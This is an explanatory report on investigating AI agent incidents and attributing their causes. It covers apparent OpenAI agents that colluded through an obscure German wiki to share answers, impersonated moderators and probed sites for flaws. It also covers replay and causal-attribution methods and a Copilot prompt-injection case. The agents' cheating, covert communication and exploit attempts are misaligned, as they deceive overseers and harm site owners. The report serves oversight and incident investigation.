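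Most of this activity took place on DSEWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen wrote *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* without seeing any of the agents' transcripts, and published it on collusion.wiki on 4 September. They had started looking for stray agents after the attack on Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, quotes their account of the search. They asked a language model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website agents might be able to write on, and its answer included early wikis. They found the activity in late August, according to Reuters.

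DSEWiki gives outsiders more information than most websites do. Before the agents arrived, the 25-year-old wiki had received only 20 edits in a decade, so almost any new edit was suspicious and the agents were easy to notice. A moderator had begun deleting their posts in early June, but the researchers recovered most of the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The wiki also publishes its visitors' addresses, so the researchers could see who had read the pages as well as who had written them.

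### Counting posts and agents

The researchers found about 18,000 posts. Roughly 17,000 were edits on DSEWiki, and the rest were presumably on other sites the agents used. About 13,000 of the edits came in the week starting 16 June, when agents began to message each other directly.

These are counts of edits, not of pages or agents, since one agent can edit the same page many times. Totals also depend on which sites a dataset covers and how it treats edits of uncertain origin. A later dataset can therefore cover more sites but contain fewer edits without contradicting an earlier one.

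The posts carried about 3,700 names that the agents had given themselves, or about five posts per name. Many names combined a word related to the task with a date, as in "OAIResearchMar26", apparently because each agent's instructions gave it a randomly chosen date. The true number of agents could be higher, because two agents with similar tasks and the same date could easily pick the same name, or lower, because one agent could use several names. The dates also don't show when the agents were active. The example above contains a March date, but no agent managed to write on DSEWiki until two months later.

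### Reconstructing the task

The agents seem to have been answering timed questions about public statistics, such as how common tobacco use was in the United States in 1990. A task usually had five questions. In one example, the agent had nearly 16 minutes to think about the first question, then waited about 43 minutes for the next. From the second question on, agents had very little time, sometimes only 65 seconds. The researchers suggest the gap may have been meant to make agents gather data that might be useful later.

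This reconstruction explains the posts well. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so an agent that found those answers could reply at once. An agent that expects to have 65 seconds also has a strong reason to learn the next question in advance, and the agents put a lot of effort into this.

The number of posts that describe this format is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agents could read each other's posts and repeat a mistake. The researchers couldn't tell whether the task was part of training or testing. If it was training, the developer may have rewarded agents for copied answers and so made the behaviour more common.

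### Who ran the agents?

The researchers concluded that OpenAI had run the agents internally. Each clue supports that conclusion only if it would have been less likely to appear had someone else been responsible.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that about half of the names referred to OpenAI. Such names are likely if OpenAI ran the agents, but about as likely if a customer ran agents that used OpenAI's models. Models from other developers sometimes misidentify themselves, and a hoaxer could choose any name.

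On DSEWiki, 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI uses Azure, but so do many other companies. A single decision about where to host the agents probably determined nearly all of these addresses, so the 17,000 edits are not independent pieces of evidence.

Within minutes of being edited, a page usually received requests from addresses that OpenAI lists for the tool ChatGPT uses to read web pages. In June alone, 380,901 requests came from these addresses. The pattern is hard to explain unless OpenAI's models were involved, but it doesn't show who was running them.

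The best technical clue that OpenAI ran the agents is the timing of visits from the company. Someone at an address registered to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June. The agents stopped the next day, after editing on 26 of the previous 30 days, and returned only briefly on 1 and 2 July. If another company had been running them, the timing would be quite a coincidence. But OpenAI might have noticed a customer's agents and blocked them.

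The number of these visitors is less certain. Thirteen addresses belong to blocks registered to OpenAI, and the researchers attributed 42 more to its employees because of similar browsing patterns. In the first version of the collusion.wiki report, they called the addresses "OpenAI-related" but later changed this to "OpenAI employee". A log also can't show what a visitor understood or told colleagues.

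The researchers have other reasons to doubt that a customer was responsible. Running this many agents for six weeks would have been expensive, and they could not find the tasks in any public test. OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have blocked some of what the agents tried.

OpenAI's response settles most of the remaining doubt. Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) reports that a spokesperson at first said the company could not meaningfully respond because it had not seen the report before publication. Nolan reports that OpenAI later described the "wiki incident" as a case of misalignment, in which an AI system fails to follow human intentions. The European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki. A company has little reason to take the blame for someone else's agents, so OpenAI's acknowledgment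 is much stronger evidence than the names or the addresses.

### Why the clues can't simply be multiplied

Before OpenAI confirmed its role, an investigator would have had to combine the other clues. The investigator could imagine 10,000 situations like this one (all the numbers here are invented). OpenAI runs the agents in 1,000 of them, a customer runs OpenAI's models in 3,000, and someone uses other models in 6,000. For each clue, the investigator then removes the situations that don't fit it.

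| Clues considered so far | OpenAI runs the agents | A customer runs OpenAI's models | Someone uses other models | Probability that it is OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 10% |
| Names | 1,000 | 3,000 | 600 | 22% |
| Reads by ChatGPT's tool | 1,000 | 3,000 | 60 | 25% |
| Azure addresses | 750 | 750 | 15 | 50% |
| Visits followed by a stop | 300 | 30 | 1 | 91% |

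The first two clues appear in every situation that involves OpenAI's models and in 10% of the others. Azure addresses appear in 75% of the situations in which OpenAI runs the agents and in 25% of the rest. The visits followed by a stop appear in 40% and 4% of these situations, respectively.

The names alone would appear in all of the OpenAI situations and in 3,600 of the other 9,000, or 40%, so they multiply the odds that OpenAI was responsible by 1/0.4, or 2.5. The reads by ChatGPT's tool, taken alone, also multiply the odds by 2.5. Multiplying the two factors gives 6.25 and a probability of 41%, but the correct probability, shown in the table, is 25%.

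This happens because the two clues are dependent. If a customer is running OpenAI's models, both tend to appear together. Once the investigator has seen the names, the reads add little. With $O$ for "OpenAI ran the agents" and $c_1$ and $c_2$ for the clues, Bayes' rule becomes

$$\frac{P(O\mid c_1,c_2)}{P(\text{not }O\mid c_1,c_2)} = \frac{P(O)}{P(\text{not }O)}\times\frac{P(c_1\mid O)}{P(c_1\mid \text{not }O)}\times\frac{P(c_2\mid O,c_1)}{P(c_2\mid \text{not }O,c_1)}$$

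The last factor depends on how likely the second clue is once the first is known. Of the 3,600 other situations with such names, 3,060 (85%) also have the reads, so the second clue contributes a factor of only 1/0.85, or about 1.2.

The error grows with the number of clues. Multiplying five clues of this kind as if they were independent would give 92%, but the correct probability could never exceed 25%, because no number of clues that the agents used OpenAI's models can rule out a customer. The visits and the stop are useful because they help to distinguish OpenAI from its customers. The table treats them as one clue, since the visits may well have led to the stop.

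### Servers, operators and models

*We found a Chinese fleet*, an investigation published in October (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026), describes agents that made more than 2,600 attempts to extract data from Amap, a Chinese map service. Some of the agents called themselves Claude, but the researchers think they were probably mistaken. An investigator who trusted the names would have blamed Anthropic, which makes Claude.

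The researchers traced all 17 of the ag
 message inboxes they inspected to Tencent's cloud servers in Hong Kong, according to TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’*. That suggests where the agents ran, but the researchers could not identify the models. Tencent attributed the activity to tests of external models, and a source familiar with its work told the researchers that the models were not Tencent's. The owner of the servers, the operator of the agents and the developer of the model can be three different companies.

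Eicher and colleagues also exchanged messages with some of the agents. One agent wrote that it was in a Tencent sandbox, an environment with restricted access. This fits the other evidence but isn't fully independent of it, because the agents had apparently already come across the researchers' preliminary report and may have been repeating it.

### The queries to the UN's data portal

The German wiki also helped Rowan H-J (2026) interpret records from a very different site, the statistics portal of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields* analyses about 16,500 queries made to the portal from 13 April to 19 June, many of which seem to be attempts to guess the names of data fields. Transluce, an AI research group, had collected the queries from a public web-scanning service.

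The main link between the portal queries and the wiki agents is a page on another wiki, FractalWiki. A user named "PublicDataResearchAgentT93214" created the page at 23:20 on 6 June, and it listed the exact addresses used in queries the portal had received at 21:06 and 22:40 that day. Rowan H-J found 54 Azure addresses behind this page and other wiki activity related to UNCTAD, and 45 of them had also been used to edit DSEWiki. Some of the queries contained labels such as "CHATGPTTEST1".

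This is good evidence that the page's author belonged to the same group as the agents on DSEWiki, whose origin OpenAI has confirmed. Cloud providers reassign addresses between customers, but that is unlikely to explain an overlap of 45 out of 54 addresses. The evidence linking the author to the queries is a bit weaker, because the scanning service publishes records of the queries and an agent could have copied the addresses from there. The short delay and the labels make this less plausible.

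The page concerns queries from only one evening, so attributing all 16,500 to OpenAI also relies on similarities in targets, methods and labels over ten weeks. Suppose an investigator is 90% sure that OpenAI's agents made that evening's queries and, if so, 80% sure that they also made the others. The probability that they made all of them is then 72%. Rowan H-J considers OpenAI's responsibility "highly likely", but doesn't know what questions the agents were trying to answer.

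Transluce's own report covers more sites and is more explicit about how certain its findings are. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, found attempts to exploit security flaws at three data providers. Based on targets, tactics and timing, they link two of these attempts to the wiki agents, but not the third, at the University of New Mexico. They consider the evidence of agent activity since 6 March fairly strong and the evidence from November 2025 weaker. Some of the activity dropped off on the same day as activity on the wiki, which is a useful clue because it doesn't depend on what the agents called themselves.

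### Searching for what is already known

Within hours of the first report, volunteers found more sites. A German AI researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, gave the wiki data to his own AI agent and told it to search elsewhere for the same odd names and phrases, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. His group, Swarmchasers, soon listed at least 14 sites with likely agent activity, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most finds consisted of only a handful of posts. The volunteers could not trace most of the new sites to any company.

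Other groups searched for identical strings of data, or for the same obscure questions, such as ones about cancer prevalence in Iowa. Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* covers six sets of findings, which Reuters could not fully verify. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents accessed more websites to communicate than originally believed* reports that one researcher counted 18 new sites, Von Arx's group found credible evidence on 23, and another investigator found it on at least ten. The overlap between these lists is a poor basis for estimating the total number of sites (a method called capture-recapture), because many of the searches started from the same wiki data.

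Starting from a known case also biases the results towards agents that resemble it. Suppose two companies each have agents that have written on 50 websites. The first company's agents often mention their developer, but the second company's agents use ordinary usernames. A search based on known names finds 40 of the sites used by the first company's agents and five of those used by the second's. The first company appears responsible for 89% of the activity, although its real share is half.

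OpenAI's agents may therefore dominate the public record partly because so many of them used the company's name. Other developers may have had fewer incidents, or their agents may be harder to recognise. Nobody can tell which from these searches alone. The record is not limited to American companies, though, since it includes agents on Tencent's servers.

This bias can also make an attribution circular. If volunteers search for usernames that contain "OpenAI", the names they find can't count as evidence that OpenAI was responsible, because the search would have returned them whoever was running the agents. The researchers found DSEWiki by looking for places where agents could write, so the names there were a clue. For a site found through its usernames, an investigator needs evidence that wasn't used in the search, such as network addresses or when the activity stopped.

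A less biased search would examine all recent edits on a random selection of wikis, including edits made under ordinary usernames. Unlike a search for known phrases, it could be used to estimate how many wikis of this kind agents had used.

### What leaves no public trace

The agents' posts on DSEWiki describe their tasks but don't include the instructions they were given, so Von Arx and the other researchers inferred that the agents were supposed to read the web without writing on it. The researchers say that the agents' chain of thought would probably provide much more evidence about the agents' motives. A post that shares an answer shows that an agent was cooperating, but not whether it recognised that this was cheating.

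Another open question is why so many agents ended up on the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that later agents may have learned during training where to look, because earlier ones had done well after using the site. OpenAI could check this against its training records, but outsiders can't.

Reading a page usually leaves no public trace. DSEWiki is an exception because it publishes its visitors' addresses, but on most sites only the owner has such logs. Volunteers would not see an agent that copied thousands of pages without editing anything. A few deleted pages are also permanently lost because the wikis did not keep very short edits.

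Outsiders can also mistake the period they investigated for the whole period of agent activity. Byrd told Fortune (2026) that the new findings pointed to agent activity both before and after the period covered by his group's original report. Nobody has searched most of the web, so the activity may have begun before the earliest known date.

Public traces can also fail to show whether an attack succeeded. Cable and colleagues found no evidence that any of the attempts on the three data providers had worked, but warned that their records were incomplete. One of the targets was the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Cable and colleagues think that incident probably overlaps with the case they describe. If it does,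 they missed a successful attack despite having tens of thousands of public records.

### How much harm did the sites suffer?

The known harm to most of the wikis was small. Reuters describes the unauthorised communication as falling short of hacking and "in some ways closer to spam". OpenAI also disputed the word "hacking", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*. The main harm to DSEWiki, which hardly anyone used, seems to have been the loss of a moderator's time. But some agents also impersonated the moderators and tried to exploit flaws in the wiki, which is more serious than spam.

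The queries to the UN's portal were more aggressive, but they averaged only about 240 a day, which a public data service can normally handle. The attempts to exploit security flaws at other data providers were a more serious kind of activity, though Cable and colleagues call the activity they observed minor in extent.

The clearest account of heavy use comes from a site owner, the Wikimedia Foundation, whose *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) describes its investigation across the sites it runs, including Wikipedia. Agents that it believes were OpenAI's made edits, almost all in areas meant for testing and none on pages that general readers see. A few edits to the settings of a citation tool were potentially malicious. Agents also tried and failed to compromise a public note-taking tool. The Foundation found no evidence that agents had used its systems to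 coordinate or had compromised its data.

The same agents made millions of automated requests, copied millions of pages and queried Wikidata, the Foundation's database of facts, hundreds of thousands of times. Volunteers who searched for unusual usernames would have missed nearly all of this. Even with its own logs, the Foundation found it difficult to establish who was responsible, and it says only that it believes the activity came from OpenAI.

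The Foundation thinks this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of the Wikidata service in May. The inaction baseline is hard to estimate because the agents were far from the only heavy users. In 2025, the Foundation reported that bots accounted for 65% of its most resource-consuming traffic. Without these agents, the service might have coped with the other bots, or it might have failed anyway.

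## How can a harm be attributed to one agent or one action?

Asking whether Wikidata would have failed without OpenAI's agents means applying the *but-for test*, which courts also use. Under this test, an action caused a harm if the harm would not have occurred without the action. The test often works. For example, if the bookshop's agent had not overwritten the address on order 57, the parcel would have gone to the right house, so the edit caused the wrong delivery.

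The but-for test fails when more than one action would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose a library's online catalogue crashes if it receives more than 1,000 requests per second. Two agents, unaware of each other, start copying it at the same moment, each sending 1,500 requests per second. Either agent alone would have crashed the catalogue, so removing just one would not have prevented the crash. The test therefore attributes the crash to neither agent, although nobody else did anything to the catalogue.

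### Actual causation

In 2001, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of causation that handles such cases, and they updated it in 2005. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares these two versions with a simpler third one.

All three definitions start from a model of the situation, with variables and rules for how they affect each other. Here, the rule is that the catalogue crashes if either agent floods it. The action and the harm must both have happened, and the proposed cause must contain nothing superfluous. The definitions also keep the but-for test, though the investigator may apply it after fixing some of the other facts.

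The original and updated versions allow the investigator to change those other facts. If the second agent had sent nothing, the crash would have depended on the first agent, so the first agent's flood is a cause. By the same argument, the second agent's flood is also a cause. To avoid counting bystanders as causes, these versions also require that the action still be enough to bring about the harm in the imagined situation, even if events along the way take the values they really had.

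The modified version lets the investigator hold other facts fixed only at their actual values. Since the second agent was also flooding the catalogue, removing the first agent's requests alone would not prevent the crash. Only removing both agents' requests would. The cause is therefore the two floods together, and each flood is only part of the cause.

Timing can change which agent counts as a cause. Suppose the first agent crashes the catalogue and the second agent's requests arrive ten seconds later, while it is still down. Under the but-for test, neither agent is a cause, because the crash would still have happened if either one had been absent. But the second agent's requests never reached a working server. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes the first agent, no crash occurs, so the first agent caused it. All three versions agree on this. To apply them, the investigator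 needs to know when the requests arrived, because otherwise this case looks the same as the one in which both agents acted at the same time.

| Case | But-for test | Original and updated versions | Modified version | Degree of responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each agent sends 1,500 requests per second at once | Neither | Both | The two together | 1/2 each |
| Each agent sends 600 at once | Both | Both | Both | 1 each |
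| The first sends 1,500 and crashes it; the second sends 1,500 too late | Neither | The first | The first | 1/2 and 0 |

Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing argument that one definition is the right one. The modified version helps an investigator because it distinguishes the first two rows. The library could have prevented a crash that needed both agents by stopping either one, but it would have had to stop both if each was enough to cause the crash alone.

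### Degree of responsibility

The last column of the table comes from Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, who use the original definition to measure how close the harm came to depending on a given action. If the action is a cause, its degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

where $N$ is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the harm depended on the action. If the action is not a cause, the degree is 0. When each agent sends 1,500 requests, one fact has to change (the other agent has to stop), so each has a degree of 1/2. When each sends 600, the crash already depends on both, so $N$ is 0 and each has a degree of 1.

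Now suppose ten agents each send 300 requests per second, and it takes at least four of them to crash the catalogue. Six agents would have to stop before the crash depended on each of the remaining four, so each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + 6), or 1/7. The ten degrees add up to 10/7, so they can't be used as shares of the damage when dividing a repair bill.

Degrees of responsibility also shrink as more agents are involved. If a handful of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done the same damage, each agent would have a very small degree of responsibility. That seems a poor reason to worry less about large groups of agents. But the measure also applies to the company that launched them. If one company launched all ten agents in the library example, the crash would not have happened without its decision, so that decision has a degree of responsibility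 of 1.

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of *blame*, which is the agent's expected degree of responsibility given what it knew beforehand. Suppose the first agent had no reason to suspect that a second one existed, and thought there was a 10% chance that the catalogue couldn't handle its requests. Its degree of blame is then 0.1. The investigator can also base the degree of blame on what the agent should have known. If the catalogue's instructions stated the limit of 1,000, the degree of blame would then be 1. Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately left intentions out of both measures.

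### Replaying a run with and without an action

These definitions assume that the investigator knows what would have happened otherwise. For a server with a fixed limit, the investigator can work this out with simple arithmetic. But an agent may act differently each time it faces the same situation, so the investigator has to estimate what it would have done by running it again.

The bookshop agent deleted the accountant's tax records while publishing sales figures. Suppose its transcript shows that it had earlier opened an old note describing the reports folder as safe to empty. To test whether opening the note led to the deletion, the investigator restores a copy of the shop's systems to the moment before the agent opened it and restarts the agent 100 times. In 50 replays, the agent opens the note as before. In the other 50, the investigator makes it open an unrelated note instead. The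 agent deletes the records in 36 of the replays with the original note (72%) and 11 of those with the unrelated note (22%).

If $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_0$ are these two shares and $n$ is the number of replays in each group, the estimated effect and its approximate 95% interval are

$$\hat p_1-\hat p_0 \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n}+\frac{\hat p_0(1-\hat p_0)}{n}} \;=\; 0.50 \pm 0.17$$

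Opening the note therefore raises the chance of deletion by somewhere between 33 and 67 percentage points.

This is an average, but the investigator wants to explain a single run in which the agent deleted the records. The two rates give a partial answer. Out of 100 runs with the note, 72 end in deletion. Without the note, only 22 would, so at most 22 of the 72 deletions would have happened anyway. If the estimated rates are right, at least 50 of the 72 deletions, or 69%, would not have happened without the note.

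The replays in which the agent repeats its original action are essential. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, studied 62 failed runs in the simulated back office of an online shop. When they restarted the agent from a random step and changed nothing, it succeeded 27.7% of the time. Someone who corrected an action, ran the agent once and saw it succeed could easily have credited the correction with a success due to chance.

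Canale and Soulis used replay to test how well language models diagnose failures. Each of 13 models read the failed runs and proposed one replacement action per run. The agent then continued five times from the replacement and five times from its original action. The best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51 points (interval 40 to 63), but the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. In one run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email. Seven models proposed rewrites that led to five successes out of five, compared with one out of five for the original email. Another model instead changed a refund one step earlier, and the agent failed all five times, compared with three successes out of five for the original action.

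Five replays per group are enough to estimate an average over 62 runs, but they provide little information about any single run. If all five replays succeed in one group and only one of five succeeds in the other, the difference is 80 percentage points, but a 95% interval suited to small samples runs from about 19 to 96 points.

### Where replay can mislead

The agent's random behaviour is the most obvious problem. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes an agent that read a test file and then fixed a bug. In a replay, it read the documentation instead and failed. The paper warns that a single pair of random continuations can't establish what an action contributed, even if reading the test file looks decisive here. Settings meant to remove randomness don't always work. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that models hosted by a provider can give different answers to identical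 inputs, partly because the calculations depend on how many other requests the provider is processing.

A replay also gives the agent a new chance at every later decision, so an early step can seem to matter when it didn't. Suppose an investigator lets the agent choose again at step 2, where it only wrote a greeting, and harm follows in 60% of the replays. The harm was avoided in the other 40%, unlike in the original run, but that may be because the agent chose differently at step 30. To address this, Shah looks for the last step at which a fresh choice still clearly reduces the harm. Comparing two sets of replays, as in the bookshop example, also helps, because the agent gets a new chance at step 30 in both.

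Two steps may also cause a harm only in combination. Changing either one then prevents the harm, so each appears fully responsible. Shah divides the effect using the *Shapley value*, which averages what each step adds over every order in which the steps could be added. In an artificial example with a known total effect of 0.91, this gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45, close to an even split. However, the Shapley value also gives an even split when either step alone would have been enough, so it doesn't distinguish the two cases, while the degree of responsibility does.

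The investigator also has to restore the agent's environment. Canale and Soulis could do this because their shop was a simulation, and they checked that every recorded action produced exactly the same response as before. Shah used mock tools and leaves real tools with side effects out of scope. Once a university has repaired its server, an agent can't be tested against the old flaw there. Some questions require less of the environment to be restored. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) keeps everything before a chosen search step as it was recorded, removes one of the ten documents the agent saw, and lets the agent continue. The paper attributes any change to the missing document, but this attribution is reliable only if the agent behaves predictably or the investigator repeats the replay enough times.

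The original model may no longer be available, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Replaying the run with another model would only show how the replacement behaves. This is a reason to preserve any model involved in a serious incident, at least until the investigation ends. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, because its developer publishes its internal parameters. Partly for this reason, about two thirds of the failures in *ReplayRCA* came from open-weight models.

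Finally, an agent may cause the same harm another way if one action is blocked. Suppose an agent breaks into a server through one flaw, and the investigator replays the run with that action blocked. The agent finds a second flaw and breaks in anyway. If it succeeds in 72% of replays with the original action and 70% without it, the action seems to have had almost no effect, although it was how the break-in happened. This is the same problem as in the library case with the late second agent. The modified definition suggests blocking the second flaw in both sets of replays, because the agent never used it in the original run, and then comparing again. The first comparison is still useful because it shows that repairing only the first flaw would barely have reduced the chance of a break-in.

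### Asking a model to name the cause

Replay takes a lot of compute, so researchers have also tried giving a language model the record of a failed run and asking which step caused the failure. Much of this work uses Who&When, a benchmark introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, in which, for instance, one agent plans and another browses the web. An algorithm designed 126 of these systems. The other, Magentic-One, was carefully built by hand, and its runs are much longer.

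For each failure, three experts identified the *decisive error*, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This is a but-for test, but the experts applied it by judgement and didn't replay any of the failures. They spent 84 hours in total and were initially unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels, which they discussed until they agreed.

Zhang and colleagues tried several ways of having GPT-4o find the decisive error. It was best at naming the responsible agent when it saw the whole record at once, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Showing it one step at a time worked best for naming the step where the error occurred, but accuracy was only 14.2%, compared with about 12% for random guessing. On the longest records, accuracy at naming the step fell to nearly zero.

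Results have improved considerably since. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, have a model trace how information passes from step to step, pick at most four suspects, and judge for each whether correcting it would have saved the run. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked several of the year's leading models. These are among the best results published in 2026:

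| Method | Agent, hand-built system | Step, hand-built system | Agent, algorithm-designed | Step, algorithm-designed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| Liao and colleagues, using GPT-4o | 74% | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| Zheng and colleagues, best model in each column | 82% | 39% | 67% | 52% |

The last two rows are not directly comparable. Zheng and colleagues' percentages seem to come from only half of the benchmark (28 failures of the hand-built system and 63 others). The 39% would then be 11 out of 28, with a 95% interval of roughly 22% to 59%. Different models also did best in different columns. Still, newer models seem able to match a specialised method built on an older one, and even the best methods seem to name the wrong step about half the time or more.

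Naming the right step can also be easier than it seems. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always choosing the last step, without reading the run, was correct for 67 to 96% of the failures they studied. In most of these runs, the agent had given up, and by convention the label marked the point where it did. Replay could confirm that a specific action put success out of reach in only 66 of 596 failures (11%). On those, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

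Another way to get reliable labels is to create the failures. A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, inserts one error into a successful run and keeps the result only if the run then fails, so the cause is known. *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark, reports 12,326 such runs. But an inserted error may stand out in ways that a natural one would not, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that the benchmark contains such cues.

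### Why side effects are harder to score

These benchmarks start from a run known to have failed, and any repair can be checked against the task's correct answer. The model only has to choose one step from a list. In an investigation of side effects, the run may have succeeded, so the model first has to decide whether there was any harm. There may also be several harms with different causes, such as a file deleted at step 12 and a misleading email sent at step 40.

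When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct answer to the original task, its step-by-step accuracy on the algorithm-designed systems rose from 15% to 26%. There is no equivalent answer key for side effects, because no single document lists everything the agent should have left alone.

A repair is also harder to define for a side effect than for a failed task, where it is a change that makes the run succeed. An agent that does nothing would avoid nearly every side effect, so an investigator could "repair" the deletion of the tax records by stopping the agent at step 1. A sensible benchmark would require a change that prevents the harm and still lets the agent finish its task. Its designers would also have to check that the change didn't cause a new harm elsewhere. The accuracy figures for Who&When don't measure how good a model would be at finding such a change.

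Side effects may in one respect be easier to attribute than the failures in Naagarajan and Streif's data. Many of those failures had no decisive action because the agent had left something undone, but most side effects involve something the agent did, so there is an action to find.

### Matching explanations to records

Finding the action that caused a harm doesn't explain why the agent took it. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapt methods from accident investigation in aviation and other industries, and sort possible explanations into three kinds. *System factors* come from how developers built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions, and its scaffolding, which is the code that passes information between the model, the user and the tools. *Contextual factors* come from the situation, such as an unclear request, a broken tool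 or a web page with malicious instructions. *Cognitive errors* are visible flaws in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

Suppose the bookshop's owner asks the agent to send a supplier a list of delayed orders. The agent attaches a spreadsheet whose last columns contain customers' home addresses. An investigator could consider at least these explanations:

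| Possible explanation | Kind of factor | Record needed to test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The scaffolding cut off the last columns before the spreadsheet reached the model | System | A log of what the scaffolding passed to the model |
| The owner asked for "everything on the late orders" | Contextual | The owner's message |
| The supplier's email contained a hidden request for addresses | Contextual | The email as the agent received it |
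| The model received the addresses but overlooked them | Cognitive | The model's exact input and its chain of thought |
| The model noticed them but took the supplier for a colleague | Cognitive | Its chain of thought |

The investigator finds that the owner's message was clear and the supplier's email was harmless. Addresses never appear in the chain of thought, which counts against the last explanation but doesn't rule it out. The file tool's log shows that the tool returned the whole spreadsheet, but nobody logged what the scaffolding did with it.

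The two main remaining explanations are that the scaffolding removed the columns before the model saw them, or that the model overlooked them. Both predict exactly the same records, because the model would not have mentioned the columns in either case. Running the spreadsheet through the old scaffolding would show which explanation is right, but if the developer has since replaced that code without keeping a copy, this test is impossible. The owner then doesn't know whether to ask for the scaffolding to be repaired or to stop giving this model customer data.

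In a real case from 2025, researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential information. According to Ezell and colleagues, public accounts left a similar gap because they did not show whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a genuine request or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs of every component's inputs and outputs, along with tool errors and a history of changes to the system. Incident reports could contain an edited version of these logs, and investigators could ask for the rest. Keeping complete logs conflicts with privacy, and most companies eventually delete users' data. According to the paper, Anthropic's default retention period in 2025 was 30 days, with up to two years for detected violations of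 its rules. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip to the Philadelphia police. If a customer's agent had sent the tip under a 30-day policy, the transcript might well have been deleted by then.

### What an agent identifier would establish

Ezell and colleagues propose storing logs with timestamps, identifiers for the session, model and component involved, and an anonymised user identifier, so that investigators can find the right log. OpenAI already allows users to include a conversation's identifier when they report a problem, which lets the company find the matching records.

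An identifier would help outsiders more if the agent also sent it with every request to a website. If the Philadelphia tip had included one, the police could have asked Anthropic about the tip in July, and Anthropic could have used the identifier to find the transcript directly. The identifier could be a number that only the company can connect to a session, so it wouldn't have to reveal who the user was.

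However, a number is as easy to copy as the names on DSEWiki. A digital signature would be harder to fake, because only someone with the operator's secret key could produce it, but an agent or a thief who obtained the key could sign requests too. A missing identifier also wouldn't show that a request came from a human, since operators who want to avoid scrutiny could leave it out.

Several agents may also share one identifier. If an agent starts ten subagents and they all use its session number, the number identifies the session but not the subagent that did the damage. Giving each subagent its own number, plus the number of the agent that started it, would solve this if the scaffolding assigns the numbers and the agents can't change them.

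Even a perfect identifier only connects a request to a run, and wouldn't show what instructions the agent had, why it sent the request, or whether the request caused the harm. In the library example, identifiers and arrival times would show how many requests each agent sent and which agent came first. The library would also need to know how many requests its catalogue could handle to tell whether either agent alone would have crashed the catalogue.

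## Can behaviour alone show whether a harm was intended?

Suppose the bookshop's server is nearly full, and the owner asks the agent to free 50 gigabytes (GB). The agent deletes a 60 GB folder that holds the only backups of the shop's accounts. The log shows which agent gave the command and when, so the cause of the loss is clear. The owner still wants to know whether the agent intended the loss, as an end or a means, or whether it was a side effect of freeing space. Nobody kept the agent's written reasoning, so the investigator can examine only its actions.

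### Two goals that predict the same deletion

The agent may have wanted only to free up space, or it may have wanted to destroy the backups. Before looking at the run, the investigator puts the probability that it wanted to destroy them at 1% (all numbers in this example are invented).

No other folder on the server is large enough. An agent that wants free space would therefore delete this one in, say, 90% of runs, and give up or ask the owner in the rest. An agent that wants to destroy the backups would delete it about as often. By Bayes' rule,

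$$\frac{P(\text{destroy}\mid\text{deletion})}{P(\text{space}\mid\text{deletion})}=\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times\frac{0.9}{0.9}=\frac{1}{99}$$

The deletion leaves the odds unchanged. Watching the agent delete this folder in 100 replays wouldn't change them either, because each deletion multiplies the odds by 1. The deletion is evidence against some other goals. For example, an agent that cared most about protecting the backups would rarely have deleted the folder.

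### Changing the situation

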